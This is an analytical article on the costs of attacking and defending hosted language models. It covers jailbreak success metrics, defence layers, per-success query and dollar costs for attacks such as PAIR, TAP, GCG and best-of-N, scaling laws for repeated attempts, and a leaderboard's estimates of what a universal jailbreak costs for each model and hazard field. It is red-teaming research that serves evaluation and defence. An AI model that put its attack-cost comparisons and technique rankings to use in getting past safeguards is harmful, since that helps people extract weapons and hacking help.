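# The costs of attacking and defending language models: jailbreaks, retraining and patching

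## What attackers and defenders of a hosted model pay for

A large language model is a program that continues text. The most capable ones are hosted, which means they run on computers that the company behind them controls. Customers reach them through a chat website or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send and receive text. The company keeps the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. In an October 2023 post quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that one reason for offering access by API was to keep control of the weights and source code. Weights suit this arrangement because, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out, a company can gather them on a few secured servers, which it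 cannot do with its researchers' know-how.

An attacker with an account pays the same prices as any other customer. Companies bill API customers by the token, a small unit of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. OpenAI calculates the charge for a request by multiplying the number of input, repeated input and output tokens by the rate for each, then adding the results. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* gave the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, a question of 500 tokens with an answer of 400 costs $0.004 plus $0.016, or two cents. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model at $0.10 and $0.50, the same exchange costs a fortieth of a cent. Longer prompts add little to the bill. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, which costs another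 two cents on Fable 5.2, and a customer who keeps resending the same passage pays a fortieth of the normal input rate for the repeated part.

### Jailbreaks and how testers count them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon or breaking into a network. Stealing a model's weights gives the thief what RAND, an American research organisation, called "direct access to the crown jewels" and a copy to run without the company's supervision. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that somebody else's AI system will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes model extraction as sending a model queries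 to reconstruct its design or weights.

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry or hacking, though studies define "most" differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the safety organisation FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives no figure and defines a universal jailbreak as a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. It also describes a milder case, in which a prompt gets past the safeguards but unblocks only requests that were probably harmless and that the company had blocked out of caution.

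The 75% is an attack success rate. In the standard form, which *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) writes out, a tester runs the attack once on each of *m* harmful requests, scores each run *S* = 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and takes the average:

attack success rate = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₘ) / *m*

One run can contain many queries, and a success on the first query counts as much as one that used the whole query budget. Two attacks that both score 80% can therefore differ a hundredfold in cost. The paper corrects for this by discounting each success for the extra queries it took. Other studies report the share of single attempts that work, which can be much lower for the same attack and also doesn't measure its cost.

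### The layers of defence

A company can act against misuse at several points in a model's life. The first is pre-training, when the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The company can leave dangerous material out of that collection so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal. Next comes safety training, in which the company trains the model further, on examples and feedback, until it declines harmful requests. Both of these layers of protection are contained in the model's weights.

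The remaining layers sit around the model. Safety classifiers are smaller automated systems that screen a model's inputs, outputs or internal signals and can block a reply. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for that model, a request that trips a classifier usually goes to a weaker model instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Monitoring examines traffic afterwards, and Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default to allow this. Monitoring can catch an attack in preparation, since an attacker will probably have to refine a technique and the failed attempts can be logged. David C, who works at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore advises firms that build on language models to log enough to notice such attempts. Account controls limit who may use which model and how much. Anthropic limits the rate of requests by usage tier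 and lets vetted security teams and biologists apply for looser safeguards. OpenAI lists a cybersecurity model, at $20 and $100 per million tokens, under a "trusted access" programme.

Anthropic calls the combination "defense in depth" and concedes that no single layer is perfect. Only a hosted model can have every layer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on a computer they control, so an attacker faces classifiers, monitoring and accounts only if they install them.

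A company can change some of these layers much faster than others. It can close an account or lower a rate limit within hours, and it can withdraw a model altogether, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026 when a US government order took immediate effect. Improving a classifier takes somewhat longer. Anthropic trained a better one in the roughly two weeks before Fable 5 returned, but it also spent that time reviewing the evidence with the government, so the period is a poor guide to how long the engineering alone takes. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

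Changes to the weights are slower. *AI Insights*, guidance that the UK government updated in March 2026, contrasts the overnight patches of ordinary software with the long gaps between model releases, which it attributes to training, fine-tuning, feedback, optimisation and testing. The contrast is fair but weaker than it was, since Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached Fable 5.2 by November. A short fine-tuning run is also much quicker than producing a new model, even with the testing that has to follow it. Changes to pre-training do take months, because removing something from the training data means training the model again from the start.

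### The claim that attackers have the cheaper side

The argument for the attacker's advantage is that an attacker pays for each query and needs only one to succeed, while the defender pays for training and has to handle every request safely.

Suppose each attempt at an attack costs two cents and has a 1% chance of working. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them cost $6 and give a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, about 95%, that at least one succeeds. On these assumptions, an attacker can probably get past a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts for a few dollars. Independence is the weak assumption, because monitoring is designed to detect patterns like 300 similar failures from one account. An attacker who loses the account has to pay for another, or for a technique that draws less attention.

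The point about covering every request also holds up to a point, because no company can list all the attacks in advance. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". The warning concerns prompt injection, but rewording also defeats a list of forbidden jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known techniques and found more than 100 million valid combinations. They also adapted public jailbreaks before testing them, because they expected companies to have patched the widely circulated versions. Patching an exact wording is easy, but it leaves most of the method intact. A classifier that recognises a type of harmful content, whatever prompt produced it, avoids some of this difficulty.

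A comparison of attackers' and defenders' costs should count only the defender's extra spending on resistance to misuse. People tend to count the whole training run, and comparing a two-cent query with a run of, say, $10 million gives a ratio of 500 million to one. But a company seldom answers a jailbreak by training a new model. When Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and left the underlying model unchanged. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company had trained the underlying model to sell it, and would have paid nearly all of that bill even without attackers.

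The two-cent figure is just as misleading, because it covers only one query, which will usually fail. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak costs about $58 and $278 on the two weakest of the latest flagship models they tested, and they found none on the other two.

*Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) offers a fairer comparison, with costs per report for both sides. It covers a related problem, software that uses a language model to repair code automatically from bug reports. The attack is a bug report written to make the software introduce a flaw. Generating one cost about $0.0003. Screening one with the most effective detector in the study cost about $0.0027, roughly nine times as much, and the detector caught only 47% of the malicious reports. Each one it missed triggered a repair run that cost $0.87 on average. The defender's disadvantage is more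 than nine to one because honest reports need screening too, but a firm can still budget for a gap of that size.

### The two ledgers

Costs on the two sides fall under six headings, and they grow with different things.

| Side | Entry | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Discovery cost | Failed attempts and working time before a jailbreak works |
| Attacker | Cost per use | Each request that applies the known jailbreak |
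| Defender | One-off cost | Each safeguard the company builds or rebuilds |
| Defender | Running cost | All traffic, nearly all of it harmless |
| Defender | False positives | Harmless requests that a safeguard blocks |
| Defender | Harm before a repair | Time until the patch, and what the jailbreak adds to tools attackers already have |

If discovering a jailbreak costs *D*, each use costs *u*, and attackers use it *n* times, the average cost per use is *u* + *D*/*n*. *S1-Evo* (2026) applies this calculation, in tokens, to an attack on decision-making models rather than chatbots. Preparing the attack for four benchmarks took 339,000 tokens on the attacker's own model, and each use afterwards took 687. Spread over the study's test cases, preparation added about 404 tokens to each use, bringing the total to 1,091. An attacker with a single target would have used more than 53,000 tokens. These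 figures exclude the fees for querying the target and the cost of people's time. Published attack costs often need checking for such omissions, because a skilled person's time can easily cost more than the API bill.

The defender's total cost over a given period is *F* + *cN* + *fMv* + *H*. *F* is the one-off cost of building safeguards, *c* is the cost of running them on each request, and *N* is the number of requests. *M* is the number of harmless requests, *f* is the share of those that the safeguards block, *v* is the loss from each such block, and *H* is the harm that attackers do before a repair. The running cost is easy to underestimate. A classifier that adds a hundredth of a cent to each request costs $100 per million requests and $100,000 per billion, even if no one attacks.

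False positives may well be the larger cost, and they are harder to estimate because most of the loss falls on customers. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately widened what it calls the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway. The classifier it added after Amazon's report flags still more routine coding and debugging. OpenAI similarly says that its stricter cyber safeguards for GPT-6.2 Astra may constrain some vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Sending a blocked request to a weaker model lowers *v*, because the customer gets a worse answer instead of none. A company that widens the margin accepts a higher *f* in return for a lower *H*.

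Unlike the other entries, *H* doesn't appear on an invoice. It depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other tools already allow. This is the first of four criteria in the severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The second is breadth, meaning whether the jailbreak is narrow or universal. The other two, how easily someone can obtain the technique and how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, correspond fairly closely to *D* and *u*.

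Attackers' and defenders' costs also affect each other. A patch limits *H*, and it limits *n* as well, because a jailbreak that no longer works has no further uses over which to spread its discovery cost. If a jailbreak costs $278 to find and attackers use it 10,000 times, the discovery cost is less than three cents per use. If the company blocks it after ten uses, the discovery cost is $27.80 per use.

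## The cost of one successful jailbreak

Papers on jailbreaks usually report results in the form "96% success after 100 queries". An attacker can't use this to estimate how many queries an attack will take, because 100 is only the maximum. Most attacks stop as soon as they get a harmful answer, so they use few queries on easy requests and all 100 on requests where they fail. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks, two of which succeeded on exactly 96% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. One averaged 17.9 queries per request and the other 27.4.

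Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, derive a more useful figure. Suppose a tester tries an attack on *N* harmful requests and spends *b̄* on each, on average. Total spending is *Nb̄*, and the number of successes is *N* times the attack success rate, so

cost per success = *Nb̄* / (*N* × success rate) = *b̄* / success rate

The number of requests cancels out. For the two attacks on Llama, the formula gives 18.6 and 28.5 queries per success.

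The average number of queries per success includes those used on failed requests, which can be most of the total. Against the more resistant of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, an attack called TAP succeeded on 22.5% of requests and averaged 85.7 queries per request, or 381 per success. About 90% of those queries went to requests on which the attack never succeeded. An attacker who gave up sooner would probably have used fewer queries per success, so the figure partly reflects the query limit the testers chose. It also describes an attacker who will accept an answer to any of the requests. Someone who needs one particular answer may need far more queries, or never get it.

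Miah and colleagues use the formula to rate defences. They divide the cost per successful jailbreak of a defended model by the cost without the defence. Their own defence cut the average success rate across seven attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%, which would make each success about five times as expensive even if attackers spent no more on each request.

### From token prices to dollars

PAIR is an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal. Against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, He and colleagues recorded a success rate of 78.5% and an average of 29.2 queries, which works out to 37.2 queries per success (29.2 ÷ 0.785). If Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra were equally easy to break, the queries for one success would cost 74 cents (37.2 × $0.02), at two cents for a query with 500 input tokens and 400 output tokens.

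The attacker also has to pay for the rewriting model and for a judge, a model that decides whether each answer is harmful. If both are small models priced at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a rewrite with 1,500 tokens in and 200 out costs $0.00025, and reading 2,000 tokens to judge an answer costs $0.0002. Over 37.2 queries, rewriting and judging add less than two cents, bringing the total to about 76 cents. If the target were also sold at the small model's price, the total would be 2.6 cents, nearly two-thirds of it for rewriting and judging.

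The 76-cent figure is an illustration and is probably far too low for today's flagship models, which are very likely harder to break than GPT-4o was. It is also the cost of one answer, whereas Timm and colleagues' estimates of $58 and $278 are for finding a universal jailbreak. Published figures for single answers on older models are even lower. *The Trojan Example* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about 1.85 cents per five-round attempt on GPT-4o and a 97% success rate, or about 1.9 cents per success.

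### Counting computation

The number of queries is an uneven measure of an attacker's effort, because some queries take much more work to prepare than others. A template attack disguises the request with one of a fixed set of templates, which takes almost no computation. PAIR runs a second model before each query. A gradient attack, which needs the target's weights, runs the target more than a hundred times to prepare a single query. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compare all three by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, much as cryptographers have long rated ciphers by the computation needed to break them. The count doesn't depend on the make of chip, and anyone who knows the hardware can convert it into hours, energy or dollars.

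Compute is estimated with the standard approximation that passing *L* tokens through a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*NL* FLOPs. A template query needs one pass through the target and one through the judge. PAIR adds a pass through the attacker's model. GCG, the gradient attack in the study, adds 128 passes to test candidate changes and an estimated three more to compute the gradient.

Ehghaghi and colleagues then draw what they call risk-compute curves. They run each attack with caps that rise from zero to ten queries, and at each cap they plot the share of requests broken against the average FLOPs spent per request. They summarise each curve with two numbers:

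- Compute to 50% risk is the average spending per request at the lowest cap at which the attack breaks at least half the requests. It is infinite if the attack never gets that far. Dividing it by the success rate at that cap gives a cost per success, which is at most twice as large.
- Average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the largest average compute, and it favours attacks that succeed early. Taken literally, that division gives the average height of the curve. The published values are in risk per trillion FLOPs (TFLOPs), which requires dividing by compute a second time.

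The study tested ten open-weight models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on two standard sets of harmful requests, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. Four of the models are successive stages of Tulu 3, whose developers released a copy after each step of training. The base model only predicts text. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers, preference training then uses pairs of better and worse answers, and a final stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The table gives the TFLOPs each attack needed to reach 50% risk, with its success rate after ten queries in brackets.

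| Tulu 3 stage | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Checkable rewards | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

Across four training stages of a single family of models, the cost of an attack peaks after supervised fine-tuning and then falls. At the last stage, the one a company would normally release, template attacks cost half as much as at the peak. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that preference training overfits to a fixed set of examples that includes few attacks, and that rewards for checkable answers lead the model to refuse less carefully, but they didn't test either explanation.

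Training aimed specifically at safety had mixed effects too. Extra reinforcement learning for safety on Qwen3 4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs for PAIR and from 21.2 to 24.5 for templates. But GCG, which never reached 50% on the ordinary version, did so with 189 TFLOPs on the safety-trained version, probably because the safety training used attacks in natural language and GCG produces strings that look nothing like it. The compute needed against the safety-trained version also varied about fivefold by subject, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least, so an average over all subjects can hide one that needs much less.

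From the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion one, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose twentyfold for GCG and 2.8-fold for templates. Most of the GCG increase arises because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as many FLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues interpret the increase as real resistance, but the fall in GCG's success rate, from 99% to 73%, is better evidence that the larger model is harder to break.

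Models of similar size differ in how hard they are to jailbreak. Among those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, templates needed from 9.2 to 52.4 TFLOPs, with Qwen2.5 7B at 22.8. GCG succeeded on 73% of requests to Qwen2.5 7B but only 36% to the smaller Qwen3 4B. At least in this size range, a model's training seems to matter more than its size.

The paper's rankings of the attacks are more reliable than its compute totals. One pass of 2,000 tokens through the judge takes about 32 TFLOPs by the paper's own formula, which is more than several of the totals it reports for whole attacks. The running times give a better estimate of the cost. For 200 requests, the template attack took up to one hour on a single graphics processor and GCG took up to ten. Assuming an hour costs $1, a success against Qwen2.5 7B costs about half a cent with templates and seven cents with GCG.

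A customer of a hosted model can't run GCG on it directly, because the attack requires the model's weights. They can instead run it on a small open-weight model and try the resulting strings on the hosted one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this, with Qwen2.5 0.5B as the small model and Qwen3 8B as the target, the strings worked on 15% of requests in one benchmark and 6% in the other. More computation on the small model soon stopped improving the success rate.

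FLOPs also don't measure the effort of inventing an attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which used the same kind of accounting earlier, acknowledges that a list of jailbreaks copied from the internet would count as zero. Copying a published method has become quick, even when it comes without working code. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that turned 30 papers into working attacks, in an average of 28 minutes each.

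### Giving every attack the same number of queries

He and colleagues measure attacks on hosted models mainly by queries to the target rather than FLOPs, because outsiders don't know how much computation a query to a closed model takes. Every attack has to query the target, testers can count the queries exactly, and companies limit and monitor them. The study allowed each of the 11 attacks up to 100 queries per request and tracked calls to the attacker's own model separately.

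Rankings changed with the number of queries allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP's success rate after five queries was 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N, which resubmits randomly altered copies of a request until one works. After 100 queries, best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. A single template, with no search, succeeded on 62% of requests at the first query, and both PAIR and best-of-N still had lower success rates after ten. A study that reports only one query budget can therefore make almost any of these attacks look like the strongest.

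Dividing average queries by success rate gives the cost of each attack in queries per success:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | More resistant gpt-oss model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 28.5 | 24.7 | 85.8 | 117.8 |
| PAIR | 35.8 | 44.0 | 258 | 37.2 |
| TAP | 17.7 | 11.5 | 381 | 32.4 |
| ReNeLLM | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 3.9 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama was cheaper to jailbreak than the 8-billion-parameter one with two of the four attacks. Best-of-N cost much less than PAIR and TAP on the gpt-oss model but was the most expensive of the four on GPT-4o. A model's cost per jailbreak therefore depends on the attack, and a sensible attacker will choose the cheapest one in that model's column.

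ReNeLLM appears to take almost no effort by this measure because it does its work before the query, by calling the attacker's model repeatedly. In a second test, with a cap of 20 queries and a different judge, it needed 11 and 15 such calls per success on the two gpt-oss models, 84 on GPT-5 and 125 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer commercial models therefore cost more to attack this way, though 125 calls to a small attacker model may cost only a few cents. He et al. also present their own attack, which succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 at an average of 7.19 queries per request, or 8.5 per success.

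The cost also depends on the attacker's model. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, which covers more than 500 pairings of attacker and target, found that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker's model. He and colleagues used attacker models with about 7 billion parameters, so an attacker with a more capable model might need fewer queries but pay more for each rewrite.

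Counting queries leaves out the length of each query, the price of tokens, the time people spend writing templates and the risk of getting caught. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* applies a discount for extra queries that is meant to reflect this risk. The discount lowers the value of a success by at most 20%, and its size was chosen rather than based on an estimate of how often monitoring works. PAIR received the full 20% discount on all three models tested because the experiment always ran it for all 20 rounds.

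A price for replacement accounts would be more informative. Suppose an account costs $5 and the company closes it after 50 hostile queries. That adds ten cents to the cost of each query, five times the cost of the tokens, and raises the total in the PAIR example from 76 cents to about $4.50.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

If every request had the same chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, the share that had not yet succeeded after *k* attempts would be (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. Measured shares fall more slowly. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues, who introduced best-of-N, reported that success follows a power law. In the simplest form of this law, the share that has not yet succeeded is roughly *Ck*^(−*ν*), where *C* and *ν* are constants that depend on the model and the attack. With *ν* = 0.5, an attacker has to make four times as many attempts to halve that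 share.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) attributes the slow decline to differences between requests. The easy ones succeed early, so those that remain are harder. Let *P* be the probability that a single answer is safe, which varies by request. If attempts on the same request are independent, all *k* answers are safe with probability *P*ᵏ, and the share of requests still unbroken after *k* attempts is the average of *P*ᵏ over all requests.

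For large *k* that average depends only on the safest requests. Halder and colleagues assume that *P* has an upper limit e^(−*μ*), and that the share of requests within a small relative distance *ε* of the limit is about *cε*^*ν*. It follows that

unbroken share ≈ *c* Γ(*ν* + 1) × e^(−*μk*) × *k*^(−*ν*)

where Γ is the gamma function, which only contributes a constant here. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, *μ* is zero and the power law remains. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful answer, *μ* is positive and the exponential factor eventually takes over. With *μ* = 0.05 and *ν* = 0.5, a hundred attempts reduce the power-law factor to 0.1 and the exponential factor to 0.007.

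The difference affects the average cost of a jailbreak. If an attacker keeps trying each request until it succeeds, the average number of attempts equals the sum of the shares of requests still unbroken after 0, 1, 2 and more attempts. Under a pure power law with *ν* at or below 1, that sum is infinite, so there is no finite average cost unless the attacker caps the number of attempts. If every request has at least a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the average is at most 20 attempts, or 40 cents at two cents each.

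In the experiments, Llama and OLMo models followed the power law when the attacker only repeated a request. Adding an optimised string to the prompt introduced the exponential factor on weaker models, such as Llama 3.2 3B. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the power law even with such a string. The exponential factor, which makes jailbreaking easier, therefore seems to require an attack that is strong relative to the model's safety training.

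*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both patterns. Biroli fitted a five-parameter model to attacks on open-weight language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 100 altered copies of each request, and predicted the results for 10,000 copies. The predictions held, and in them *ν* drifts upward with more attempts instead of staying constant. On this account, the exponential factor may come from testing too few requests. Once an attack has succeeded on all but the hardest of a few hundred requests, the rest of the curve describes only that request, and the curve for a single request is always exponential.

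That plausibly explains some curves but doesn't settle the matter. Biroli mostly altered requests by adding noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which a customer of a hosted model can't do. A check with altered characters did fit the same theoretical model, however. The theory also excludes attacks like GCG, which Halder and colleagues used to produce their optimised strings.

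The choice of curve matters because testers often make a few attempts and extrapolate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does this with a method that implies an exact power law, and warns that a model can look robust on one attempt and weaken quickly over many. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) measured success against FLOPs and fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, so more compute eventually adds very little. They also found that attacks that rewrite prompts gain more per FLOP than those that rely on optimisation.

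### What automated judges get wrong

Nearly all of these figures depend on a language model to classify answers as harmful or safe. Ehghaghi and colleagues publish an example in which PAIR started with a request about downloading pirated files and, after several rewrites, ended with one about sharing open-source software. The target gave a harmless answer, but the judge marked it unsafe. The judge was given only the latest version of the request, so it couldn't detect that the topic had changed. Harmful answers also get counted as safe. The same judge was given only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, and the software counted an answer as safe whenever it couldn't interpret the judge's verdict.

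False successes make attacks look cheaper than they are. If only half of the recorded successes are real, the true cost per success is double the published one. The chance of recording a false success also grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent. After 100 attempts at a request that the model always answers safely, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that the study has recorded a success. The search stops at that false success, which also lowers the average number of queries.

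Best-of-N is probably the attack most exposed to this problem, because it relies on many attempts. Biroli repeated the analysis of two models with a second judge, then again counting only answers that both judges marked as harmful, and the extrapolation held both times. Fang and colleagues used the same judge for 30 attacks on ten models, which makes comparisons fairer but doesn't remove any bias in that judge. Even a correct verdict doesn't establish that the answer would be much use to the attacker.

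## The cost of finding a reusable jailbreak

An attacker who needs many harmful answers can search for a new jailbreak for each one or look for a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that keeps producing accurate harmful information through a process with many steps.

The table below compares searching for a separate jailbreak for each request with reusing a universal one. A separate search costs 76 cents per answer, the illustrative figure calculated above for a model no harder to break than GPT-4o. A universal jailbreak costs two cents per request and works on three-quarters of requests, so each answer costs 2.7 cents. This excludes the initial cost of finding the jailbreak, which the table takes from the FAR.AI tests described below.

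| Answers needed | Separate search for each | Universal, found for $58 | Universal, found for $278 | Universal, found for $14,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $7.60 | $58 | $278 | $14,200 |
| 100 | $76 | $61 | $281 | $14,203 |
| 1,000 | $760 | $85 | $305 | $14,227 |
| 10,000 | $7,600 | $325 | $545 | $14,467 |

A $58 jailbreak pays for itself after about 80 answers, a $278 one after about 380 and a $14,200 one after about 19,000. On a model that resists single-answer attacks better than GPT-4o did, separate searches would cost more, so each jailbreak would pay for itself after fewer answers. The discovery cost can also be spread over other people's uses, since the finder can sell a universal jailbreak or post it online.

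OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives another reason to worry more about reusable jailbreaks than others. Serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's cost rises exponentially. The cost rises exponentially only if one block ends the whole attempt. In that case, an attacker who gets through 95% of the time completes 100 exchanges in one attempt out of 170, while one who gets through 99% of the time completes them in more than one out of three. If the attacker can retry a blocked exchange, the cost rises in proportion to the number of exchanges, so 100 exchanges at 76 cents each cost $76. Real attacks probably fall between these two cases, because companies close accounts after repeated blocks but seldom after one.

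### FAR.AI's test of 1,500 candidates

The most detailed public estimate of discovery costs comes from the AI Security Leaderboard. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four flagship models through their APIs: Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They built 1,500 candidate jailbreaks by combining techniques from a collection of 67. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500, favouring techniques with a good record.

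The candidates had to work on a set of 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests are for technical content that is dangerous whatever reason the user gives, and two outside specialists reviewed each of these. In the other half, the user states a harmful purpose.

Running every candidate on every request would have taken 540,000 runs per model, so Timm and colleagues used a funnel with three stages and applied it separately to each field:

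| Stage | Requests per field | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage took 60,000 runs per model, a ninth of the full number, and only the candidates that passed it were tested further. A run counted as a success if it satisfied three automated judges. One assessed how fully the answer complied, another whether it addressed the request, and the third how much of the expected harmful content it contained.

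| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Grok 4.5 sometimes gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. The testers sent each request ten times with no disguise, and Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 180 technical requests. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one request, and Fable 5 did so for none.

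Expert guidance made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the red-teamer's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The red-teamer's candidates seem to have exploited the same weaknesses as the random ones, but more effectively, since their success rates across fields and models correlated closely with those of random search (0.93). Someone who already had the red-teamer's list would need to test only one or two candidates on average. The $58 and $278 are therefore prices for an attacker who has good tools but doesn't know which techniques work.

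In the technical report for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, most of the universal jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one field, and none worked on Grok 4.5 in biology. The report therefore doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field tested.

### How the dollar estimates work

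The $58 and $278 are simple averages: total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Working backwards, the random search cost about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. An appendix to the report models a more realistic attacker, who needs only one universal jailbreak, tests candidates in random order and stops at the first that passes. With the symbols slightly simplified, the expected cost in a given field is

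cost = *c* × [*K*₁ + *s*(*K* − *K*₁)] × (*V* / *W*) × *R*

The terms are as follows:

- *c* is the average price of one attempt, given the tokens used and the model's API rates.
- The square bracket is the average number of attempts spent on each candidate. The attacker screens a candidate on *K*₁ = 8 requests and drops it unless at least four succeed. A share *s* of candidates survive, and each survivor gets a full test of *K* = 103 requests, including the original eight. A test of that size passes a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% no more than 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 85% at least 80% of the time.
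- *V*/*W* is the average number of candidates the attacker goes through. *V* is the number in the pool, and *W* is the sum of each candidate's chance of passing both the screen and the full test. For the full test, the model adjusts measured success rates first, treating anything up to 50% as worthless and anything from 90% as fully reliable.
- *R* is a correction for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the working candidates have no techniques in common, and it would equal 10 if there were ten equally good ones that were all identical.

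Suppose an attempt costs five cents, a tenth of candidates pass the screen, a pool of 1,000 has *W* = 20, and *R* = 2. The attacker averages 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, which costs 87.5 cents. Going through 50 candidates therefore costs $43.75, which the correction doubles to $87.50.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
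| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Screening saves the attacker a lot of money. Without it, costs outside biology rise to between $719 and $954 on Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 on Gemini. When Timm and colleagues varied the other settings, the dollar figures changed but the ranking of the models did not.

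The ranking of fields is less stable. Cyber is Grok's cheapest field by the simple average, at $24, but in the table it is the most expensive of the four that broke. The report doesn't explain this reversal. The correction for near-duplicates could produce it if many of the cyber jailbreaks are similar.

The correction factor *R* is hard to justify for the attacker in the model, who draws candidates at random. This attacker will find one of ten working jailbreaks just as quickly whether or not the ten resemble each other. The resemblance matters later, because a single patch may block all ten. *R* is therefore more relevant to how long a weakness will last than to the cost of finding it, and the cost estimates would be lower without it.

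### What the lower bounds mean

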